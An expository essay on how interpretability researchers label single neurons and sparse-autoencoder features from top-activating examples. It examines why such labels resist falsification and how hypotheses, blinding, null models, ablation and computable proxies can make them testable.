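# Falsifiability and blinded protocols in research on single neural network units

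## How neurons are labelled from examples

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Reading the weights one by one explains little, so interpretability researchers look for other ways to work out what trained networks compute. One long-standing method is to examine single units of a network, find the inputs that activate each unit most strongly, and give it a short label such as "airplane" or "legal text". Some researchers, notably Leavitt and Morcos in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), object that such claims are seldom falsifiable, meaning that usually no possible observation would clearly count against them. The proposed remedies are mostly long-established practices from medicine and psychology, such as writing the hypothesis down in advance, picking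 the units at random, and blinding the raters, which means keeping from them any information that could bias their judgement.

### Units and their activations

A unit is one component of a network that a researcher studies on its own, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In networks that classify images, the usual unit is a convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so its output for one image is a coarse map of numbers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$ as $a_u(x,p)$. Their network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and its last convolutional layer has 512 units.

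A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of the units that researchers label are in its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes how these units compute their activations. At each position, the model represents the text so far as a vector $\mathbf{x}$, a list of numbers. Unit $i$ has its own learned vector $\mathbf{k}_i$, and its activation is $\max(0, \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles or further apart. For the sentence "I love dogs", each unit gives three activations, one after "I", one after "I love" and one after the whole sentence. The model in the paper had 65,536 such units.

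To compare whole images or documents, a researcher has to reduce a unit's responses across positions to one number per input. A common choice is the maximum. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), for example, scores an input by the unit's strongest response at any position in it. Under this rule, a long document can rank at the top because of a single word.

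### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to more than one thing. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) shows a unit that fires on dog faces and on arrays of dots. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic when it responds to one. The distinction is not always sharp, because a dog's face is roughly three dark dots on a paler ground, and one could argue that the 2013 unit responds to a single concept.

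One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of them. If so, the sensible thing is to look for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. It takes the vector of activations in one layer of the first network and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large set:

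$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction present for this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the total size of the $f_i$. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input. Each direction is a feature, with $f_i$ as its activation, and researchers treat it as a unit like any other.

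Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely produced 4,096 features. Training gives each feature a number, such as 3450, but no meaning. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, and there are eight times as many features to label as there were neurons.

### The labelling procedure

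The core of the procedure has changed little since 2013, when Girshick and colleagues singled out a unit, computed its activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions, discarded overlapping ones and displayed the highest scorers. These are the unit's top-activating examples. With the naming and the publishing added, the usual steps are:

1. Run a dataset through the network and record the unit's activation on every input.
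2. Rank the inputs by activation.
3. Look at the top few, often with the responsible words or image regions highlighted.
4. Name the theme they share.
5. Publish the label, with the clearest cases as illustrations.

At first, people labelled neurons themselves, using different rules. Geva and colleagues (2020) gave graduate students the top 25 text fragments for each of 160 units and asked for every pattern that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. For *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), some of the paper's authors spent one to two minutes on each neuron, typically reading 20 snippets. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. A unit whose top examples split evenly among three themes would meet Geva and colleagues' criterion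 but not the one in *Softmax Linear Units*.

Language models now do much of the labelling. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Just over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, which by OpenAI's reckoning means that they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a similar existing method for image networks, in which researchers pass the images with the highest activation scores to a language model with a prompt, perhaps after masking the patches where the feature is inactive. Most methods still derive labels from top-activating examples, according to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026). *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a re-examination of published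 features, repeats a caution from 2024 that machine-written labels are only hypotheses about what a feature might correspond to.

### Where the researcher chooses

The procedure looks mechanical, but at four points someone makes a choice that can change the label or the impression it leaves.

Girshick and colleagues displayed six of the 256 distinct units in their layer in the main text and described them as a representative sample, which readers have to take on trust. Bricken and colleagues say that the features in their detailed case studies are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and they scored a wider set separately. Choosing units at random guards against selective examples, but the sample represents only the pool from which it is drawn. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) drew 1,000 image features at random, but first removed those that fire very often, never or almost never,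 and those that respond more to backgrounds.

The label a neuron receives can depend on which dataset its examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the same language model on several collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they opened with a date and recounted an event. In novels, they described people pulling a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Any one of these collections would have supported a confident label. Across four collections, the neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. A held-out prediction test, which checks a label on inputs that weren't used to write it, can reveal that a label fits only one dataset, provided that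 some of those inputs come from a different source.

Top-activating examples show only what a unit responds to most strongly. Bricken and colleagues observe that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in these examples but not at lower activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying that this problem had made them more pessimistic about their measure. Their raters also saw no negative examples, such as text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, unless these happened to appear in the same snippet.

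Some recent work uses more than the top-activating examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each label on up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the unit's range of nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds documents on which the feature is inactive, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* adds inputs that closely resemble the top ones but do not activate the neuron. Held-out tests also check the effect of this choice if they cover weak and zero activations as well as strong ones.

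Several descriptions usually fit the same few examples. To avoid having people choose among them, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored every unit against a fixed list of about 1,200 visual concepts. The score is the image area that both the unit and the concept cover, divided by the area that either covers, and the best-scoring concept becomes the label. For one unit, the method gave "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Testing the unit on a window blind would help distinguish these labels, because a blind has horizontal lines but is not a crosswalk. People still influence the label when they choose the list, because a concept missing from it can never be selected.

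The other problem with wording is vagueness, since a loose enough label fits anything. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the language model that judges its features to be conservative about labels such as "things" or "important words", and about broad lists separated by commas. Researchers can reduce problems with wording by fixing a precise hypothesis before seeing the test data. Blind labelling also helps, because raters who do not know where a unit came from cannot tilt their labels towards the model they favour. Measuring agreement between raters shows how much a label depends on who wrote it.

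### Three claims in one label

Labelling a unit "airplane" can mean that it responds to airplanes, so its activation rises when the network is shown one. It can also mean that the unit responds only to airplanes, so a high activation is good evidence of an airplane. Or it can mean that the network uses the unit for airplanes, so changing the activation should change what the network does with pictures of them. If the unit's top twenty examples all contain airplanes, they show that its strongest responses are to airplanes. They don't show how it responds to other airplanes, what else activates it more weakly, or whether the rest of the network uses its activation.

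Bricken and colleagues tested separately whether feature 3450, which they labelled "Arabic script", responds only to Arabic, whether it responds to all Arabic, and whether the model uses it. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so "responds only to Arabic" is a fair approximation overall. The share rose with activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The feature did not respond to all Arabic, as it was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different feature fired. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, which is evidence that the model uses it.

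*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two ways to read a neuron's label. It can be read as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a concept, or as the claim that the neuron is a causal link through which the concept affects the output. The paper used this framework to test the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

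Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class or concept than to others. It is a matter of degree, so a selective unit may also respond to other things. For example, unit 150 in the scene classifier of Bau and colleagues is selective for airplanes but not exclusive to them. A simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate set of images with 85.6% accuracy when both groups counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

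Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero, or to some other fixed value, and seeing how the output changes. It gives evidence about whether the network uses the unit. In the same network, Bau and colleagues removed the four units whose individual removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts. These units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%, so the network does rely on them for this task. The drop alone does not show that it relies on them *as* detectors of snow or trees. Leavitt and Morcos add that ablation only reveals how a network performs without a unit that was there throughout its training.

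### An invented neuron: "months of the year"

Suppose a researcher wants to label a hypothetical neuron in the middle of a language model. The researcher runs a collection of news articles through the model, records the neuron's highest activation in each snippet, ranks the snippets and reads the top 20. In every one, the neuron activates most strongly on the name of a month, as in "in early October", "the March ruling" and "between June and August". The researcher labels the neuron "months of the year". All 20 snippets fit the label, so the neuron easily passes the 80% rule of Elhage and colleagues, and the examples would look convincing in a paper.

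The 20 snippets do not record how many neurons the researcher looked through before finding this one, so they don't show how common such neurons are. News also contains many dates, so in a collection of novels the same neuron might peak on something else, as neuron 221 did. Further down the ranking, it might fire on "Tuesday", "spring", "fiscal quarter" or the "may" in "you may leave", and it might not fire on "Sept.". "Dates", "months" and "capitalised words for times" all fit the top 20 equally well, but they lead to different predictions about whether the neuron fires on "Tuesday".

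To test what the network uses the neuron for, researchers can ablate it and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting text around the names of months. It might not get worse if other neurons carry the same information. In that case, the label could accurately describe when the neuron fires but not what the network needs it for.

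## Why labels built on selected examples resist refutation

Suppose a second researcher tests the "months of the year" neuron on new text and finds that it also fires on "Tuesday". The label's author can widen it to "calendar terms". If the neuron doesn't fire on "Sept.", she can narrow the label to "months written out in full". If it fires on something unrelated to time, such as the names of cricketers, she can call the neuron polysemantic and keep "months of the year" as one of the things it responds to. After each change the label again fits everything known about the neuron, and nobody has to report that the original label failed.

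Revising a label to fit a counterexample is honest, and the new label might be right. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on language models, mentions a "horse racing" neuron that turned out to respond to racing in general when researchers wrote new contexts for it. Their testing led to a wider label, which was presumably better. But an author who has fitted a label to a counterexample can't count that counterexample as evidence for the label, so the new label needs testing on fresh inputs.

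Widening a label makes it harder to contradict but less informative. The label "words", for example, would fit almost any neuron in a language model. Narrowing a label keeps it informative but can turn it into a list of exceptions. Calling the neuron polysemantic makes the label hardest to refute, because no further activation counts against it unless the author listed the concepts in advance.

The author can also claim only that a neuron for months exists somewhere in the network. That claim is falsifiable, since someone could check every neuron and find none. But it is weak, because the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI labelled gives a researcher 307,200 chances, one per neuron, to find a neuron whose top 20 snippets all contain months. Leavitt and Morcos add that proving something exists rarely shows whether it matters to how the network works.

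Existence claims have scientific value, especially when there was good reason to expect the opposite. Exploration is also valuable, because nobody can write a precise hypothesis about a neuron that nobody has looked at. Leavitt and Morcos accept this and call intuition "an indispensable first step".

### The argument of Leavitt and Morcos

Leavitt and Morcos object that researchers often treat an intuition about a network as a result, when they should be starting to test it. Their main complaint is that many papers state no hypothesis, or state one without saying what the results would look like if it were false. For example, a researcher who claims only that "this neuron represents months" hasn't specified how much more strongly the neuron should respond to months than to other words, or what to expect if it represents something else.

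A striking image can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it depicts the network faithfully. Leavitt and Morcos argue that inspecting such images can reinforce what a researcher already believes, much like a Rorschach test. They also note that researchers may unintentionally pick the most impressive cases.

Critics also complain that researchers seldom check whether the methods themselves work. Their best evidence comes from saliency maps, heatmaps that supposedly show which parts of an image led to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People found the maps convincing because edges stand out to the human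 eye.

Labels are also hard to refute without quantification. Nobody can inspect enough images by eye to cover all the models, inputs and settings that matter. Inspection by eye also lets researchers decide along the way which observations to exclude and which comparisons to make, choices that psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom.

Finally, researchers produce explanations for people but seldom run controlled experiments to see whether people benefit. In a 2017 experiment, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images. A 2020 experiment found that saliency maps had only a weak benefit.

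The evidence on random weights and on human subjects all comes from saliency maps, so it shows that attractive explanations can fail, but not that neuron labels do. For single units, Leavitt and Morcos rely on studies that removed or suppressed selective units, and on an analysis of three assumptions that a visualisation leads people to make. These are that the visualisation represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's. Someone who accepted all three about the months neuron would believe that the 20 snippets are typical of what activates it, that the model handles months in that neuron, and that the rest of the model consists of similar neurons for other things.

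To show how the visualisation can misrepresent the neuron, they borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár. Imagine a neuron that detects Gaussian noise, meaning images in which the brightness of every pixel varies randomly around mid-grey. Suppose its activation rises with the probability of the image under that distribution. If $\mathbf{x}$ lists how far each of the $n$ pixels is from mid-grey, and $\sigma$ is the usual size of the variation, the probability density is proportional to

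$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The neuron's activation is highest when every pixel is mid-grey, so a method that generates its "optimal" input produces a plain grey square. A researcher who saw only that square might label the neuron "plain grey surfaces". But real samples of noise look like television static, and nearly all of them lie about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from the grey square, which is $100\sigma$ for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

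The example is a stronger argument against generated images than against the ranking procedure used for most labels. If the researcher ranked real noise images instead, the top ones would still be static, and the label "noise" would be correct. But with ranking too, the input with the highest activation may not resemble the inputs that usually activate the neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers state specific, falsifiable hypotheses (they grade a few examples from very weak to strong) and prefer hypotheses about how a change inside the network will affect its output. They also advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, show where their examples fall in the whole distribution, quantify what they can, and test with human subjects whether an explanation informs anyone. Their advice does not include choosing units at random, blinding raters or preregistering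 hypotheses, although these practices address the cherry-picking and experimenter bias they worry about.

### One neuron, several concepts

The experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, examined whether top-activating examples represent a neuron. Other neurons behaved like neuron 221, whose apparent concept changed from song meanings to dated events to objects pulled from pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew 25 neurons at random and showed two annotators each neuron's ten most activating sentences from one collection of text. They did the same for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of all the neurons, and added 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. The annotators looked for a pattern in each set, defined as any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, without knowing whether the set's sentences were top-activating or random.

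Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns reflected something the top sentences had in common. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, and those patterns covered about seven in ten sentences, as the patterns for neurons did. BERT is unlikely to have learned a separate concept for almost every arbitrary direction. If it didn't, a shared theme among a unit's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the unit represents that theme, because a researcher would find one nearly every time.

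Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a theme. Unusual sentences also contribute. The 1% of Quora questions most distant from the rest supplied 48% of the top activations in that collection, although the illusion persisted without them. Some patterns may also have come from the annotators, since one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

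The study does not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. When the researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation, they found some words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. Chance alone would produce it for about 1.7% of pairs in a single collection and almost none in all four. The words that showed this pattern for the most neurons were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which have no particular connection to songs.

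The "neurons" here are the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer summary of a whole sentence, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally. The result may not hold for units inside the feed-forward layers, which have one activation per token. Each label for neuron 221 also remains accurate for the collection it came from. "Song meanings, in Quora questions" accurately describes the neuron's top examples, but a researcher who narrows the label this way no longer claims that the neuron has one meaning.

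### The sentiment neuron

A neuron's label can be accurate even if the network keeps the information elsewhere. The best-known case is from 2017, when Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a language model on Amazon reviews to predict text. The model was an LSTM, an older design that processes text in order and updates a running summary. Although the training data did not mark which reviews were favourable, one neuron in the summary strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative. This was a valuable existence claim because few people would have expected it.

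Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment prediction depended on the sentiment neuron. They trained a simple classifier three times to predict a review's sentiment from the activations at the end of the review, using all the neurons, all except the sentiment neuron, and the sentiment neuron alone.

| Reviews | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
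|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB, full-length reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three of the datasets and slightly raised it on the Stanford dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford dataset, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. They conclude that the model stores a meaningful amount of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

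That conclusion seems right, but the label holds up rather well in the test. The neuron alone is 84% to 92% accurate, and when the researchers retrained the language model from scratch, a similar neuron appeared with its sign reversed. It is unusual for a single neuron to roughly match even a poorly performing sample of 100 others. The test does refute the stronger claim that this neuron holds all or most of what the model has learned about sentiment.

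The experiment also does not show how the LSTM uses the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. They did not set the neuron to zero inside the LSTM to see how its text predictions would change. Leavitt and Morcos describe the result as a minimal effect on "the network's ability to detect and label sentiment", which is a slightly broader claim than the experiment supports.

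The wording of the label may also be wrong. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. "Sentiment of the last few words" might therefore better describe what the final activations hold. Because this test covered all the neurons together, it is only weak evidence about the sentiment neuron itself.

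### Tests of whether selective units matter

One neuron could be a special case. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective units in general matter more to a network than unselective ones. They worked with image classifiers and measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

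Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then ablated units and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from its removal was 0.095, close to no relationship. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units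 again did no more harm than removing others. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, called in a summary of the work for explanations of all neurons, not just those that are easy to interpret.

Ablating one unit at a time can miss information that other units also carry. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units both singly and cumulatively in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the single ablations agreed with the earlier result, but the cumulative ones suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

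An average over all classes can also hide damage to one of them. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes while accuracy for others rose to compensate. The affected class was not always the one the unit was selective for, which weakens the case for reading a unit's function from its label. Other results favour the labels. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) found that some neurons in an LSTM specialise in a few of the categories that the network assigns to text. Dropping an arbitrary neuron had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping the specialised ones predictably and significantly lowered accuracy on their categories. Similarly, when Bau and colleagues removed four units from a scene classifier, it lost much of its ability to recognise ski resorts.

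The relationship may also differ between kinds of network. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) measured how accurate a model was on the inputs that activated each neuron. An image classifier was more accurate when its more interpretable neurons were active, with a correlation of 0.31. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another tended to be less accurate when its more interpretable neurons were active. The paper's explanation is that the neurons a simple rule can describe were picking up shortcuts in the data.

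To avoid relying on networks that trained with the missing unit in place, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training rewards selectivity. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting.

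On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained with no added pressure on selectivity had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even networks with a selectivity of 0.12 were as accurate as the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and strong pressure reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%.

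The networks did not simply shift the same selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination with the greatest selectivity and found that this maximum fell as well. It remained higher than the selectivity of the single units, as one would expect of a maximum.

This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective units, and Leavitt and Morcos limit the finding to such classifiers. It is weaker evidence about the selective units that ordinary training does produce, because a network may use those units even if it could have been trained to work without them.

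Defenders of neuron labels can also object that these experiments test a unit's importance, not the accuracy of its label, and that an unimportant unit can still have an accurate label. They can add that class selectivity is a narrow measure. A unit that detects curves would respond to many classes and score low, although "curves" might describe it perfectly. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features like curves, and that their results might not carry over to them.

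Both points seem correct, and they are enough to defend a label used only to describe when a unit fires. A researcher who uses the label to explain what the network does also needs evidence that the unit contributes to the network's behavior, and the unit's selectivity is not enough to show this.

### From neurons to features

Superposition could explain most of these failures. If networks store concepts in superposition, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes, researchers were labelling the wrong units. A neuron with a small part in representing songs, dates and briefcases would seem to represent whichever of them a collection of text happened to contain. Researchers could remove one neuron and still read sentiment from the others. On this view, they should label features instead of neurons.

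Leavitt and Morcos urged researchers to study representations that are spread across neurons, and work on sentiment now does this. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) studies a direction for sentiment in a small version of GPT-2, and finds that a few neurons contribute to it far more than the rest. One seems to fire on words like "however" when they follow something negative. The researchers based that description on Neuroscope, a website that shows the text that most activates each neuron. The main claim is about a direction, but the labels for the neurons that contribute to it still come from top-activating examples.

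Top-activating examples are no safer a basis for labelling directions than for labelling neurons. The BERT annotators found a pattern for 82% of *random* directions. If other models are similar, a convincing set of top examples for a feature is not evidence that the autoencoder has found the right direction. Features also give a researcher more ways to explain a counterexample. Where the "Arabic script" feature of Bricken and colleagues missed some Arabic, they could point to another feature that fired there. That explanation was reasonable, and they had checked it. But with thousands of features, some other feature will often be active where the expected one is not. A researcher can also say that a larger autoencoder would have separated the concepts properly.

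Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 critique to this newer work. They think research that intervenes on a model's internals better meets the critique's standards because its hypotheses are more often "weakly to moderately falsifiable". For example, the prediction that strengthening a feature will make a model write more about months can turn out to be wrong.

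In their view, many such claims about features still fall short. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, so its role stays unclear. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. In a 2024 case they cite, a feature associated with refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text, much as happened with neuron 221.

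They also give an invented example of two labels that the data cannot separate. Suppose that in a translation model's training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron determines whether the model chooses a masculine word. "Doctor" and "male" fit this neuron equally well. The choice matters because only the first label means that the model is biased. Telling them apart requires text with female doctors or with men in other jobs. The same would be true if the unit were a feature.

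Lee and colleagues rate sparse autoencoders "Maybe" on both falsifiability and prediction, and fail them on reproducibility. None of the four families of methods they compare meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements in a position paper that draws on other people's experiments. The paper also reports successes, such as a set of autoencoders for computer code that helped a language model with tasks involving regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

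The move to features therefore answers part of the critique. It gives a plausible reason why so many neurons don't fit a single label, and it has come with more experiments that change a unit and measure the effect. But it doesn't by itself stop an author from revising a label after the fact, and it adds a difficulty that doesn't arise with neurons. Anyone with a copy of BERT can examine neuron 221, while feature 3450 exists only in one autoencoder, and Lee and colleagues point to evidence that the concepts an autoencoder recovers depend on its training data. If a second autoencoder contains no such feature, it is unclear whether the original label was wrong or the second autoencoder missed the feature.

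## Writing a hypothesis about a unit that can fail

Researchers who decide beforehand which results would count against a label can't easily explain those results away. Leavitt and Morcos show how to do this by rewriting one claim about selective neurons in general three times, from "very weak" to "strong". The same revisions suit a claim about a single neuron, and the right-hand column applies them to the invented "months of the year" neuron.

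| Grade | Claim about selective neurons | Claim about the months neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | The neuron is central to how the model deals with time. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, a search should find selective neurons. | If the model represents months, a search should find a neuron whose top 20 snippets all contain months. |
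| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | If the model needs the neuron to predict the text after a month, ablating it should make those predictions worse. |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for one feature should lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, ablating a combination should do more damage. | Ablating the neuron should harm predictions after months more than predictions after other words. If the model spreads months over many neurons, ablating a combination of them should do more damage. |

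The very weak claim makes no prediction, because "foundation" is so vague that nobody could say what a network would look like if selective neurons were not its foundation. The weak claim predicts that a network contains selective neurons, and a search might find none. But finding some would mean little, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. A few might turn up by chance, and a network might contain them for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

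Researchers can estimate what a search would find even if their hypothesis were false by running it on a null model, a comparison system that should lack the claimed structure. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Because a shuffled model might also contain a feature that fires only on "October", such a feature would be poor evidence that training had taught a model about months. A feature that fires on the names of all twelve months would be better evidence.

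The average claim adds a causal test and specifies the outcome, a fall in accuracy, but it still lacks a comparison. Ablating almost any neuron might reduce a network's accuracy slightly, so the fall supports the hypothesis only if ablating unselective neurons reduces accuracy less. Morcos and colleagues made that comparison in 2018 and found that selective neurons mattered no more than the others.

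Under the strong claim, ablating the neurons should do more damage on the relevant inputs (round objects, for example, if the neurons respond to curves) than on others, and the damage should grow with the neurons' selectivity. A rival explanation is that networks rely on combinations of neurons. In that case, ablating a combination should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

Even this version is open to dispute because it doesn't specify how close to proportional the damage must be, or how much extra damage would favour the rival. Leavitt and Morcos say that the two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, although elsewhere in the paper they note that ablating single neurons can't show whether selectivity is sufficient. The stronger claims are all about what neurons contribute to the network. A label that only describes when a neuron fires needs a different test, which requires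 a way to decide whether the concept is present in each input.

### Computable stand-ins for concepts

For a few concepts, a short program can decide. Bricken and colleagues wrote such programs for DNA sequences, Arabic script, Hebrew and base64, a format that represents files such as images as long strings of letters, digits and two symbols. Each program gives a string of text $s$ the score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

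The top line is the probability of the string under a simple model of the concept, and the bottom line is its probability in the training data as a whole. The model for DNA picks each character at random from A, T, C and G, so any given eight-letter string has a probability of $1/4^8$, or about 1 in 65,000. "TGGAGTCA" is much rarer than that in ordinary text, so its score is positive. The researchers scored at least two tokens at a time, because a single token like "CAT" also occurs outside DNA. For Arabic and Hebrew, they relied on each script having its own range of character codes.

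They then measured the correlation between the stand-in and the activation of the matching feature. It was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

It is harder than it looks to say which of these figures are good. For DNA, the researchers reduced the score to a yes or a no. Suppose a unit fires on every token of a rare concept and on nothing else, and that its activations, when it fires, have an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its correlation with a perfect yes-or-no stand-in is then approximately

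$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If the activations vary a lot, so that $\sigma$ equals $m$, this comes to 0.71, so 0.8 is very good by this standard. A researcher who required 0.75 would reject this unit, which fits its label perfectly, only because it fires more strongly on some examples than on others.

Bricken and colleagues kept the base64 label despite its low figure of 0.38. They think the main problem is that the stand-in is too broad, since it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and activate a different feature. Their other evidence favours the label. Examples from across the feature's range of activations are mostly base64, the feature makes the model more likely to predict base64 tokens, and a second model, trained from a different random starting point, has a very similar feature.

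Their explanation is plausible and testable. If the feature fired equally strongly on all base64 tokens and on nothing else, and the stand-in accepted $n$ times as many tokens, the correlation would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.38 would require the stand-in to accept about seven times as many tokens as the feature fires on, or three and a half times as many if the activations varied as much as in the example above. Counting the hexadecimal strings in the data would show whether they are that common. These strings are probably not the whole explanation, because the feature also misses single digits inside base64, where another feature fires.

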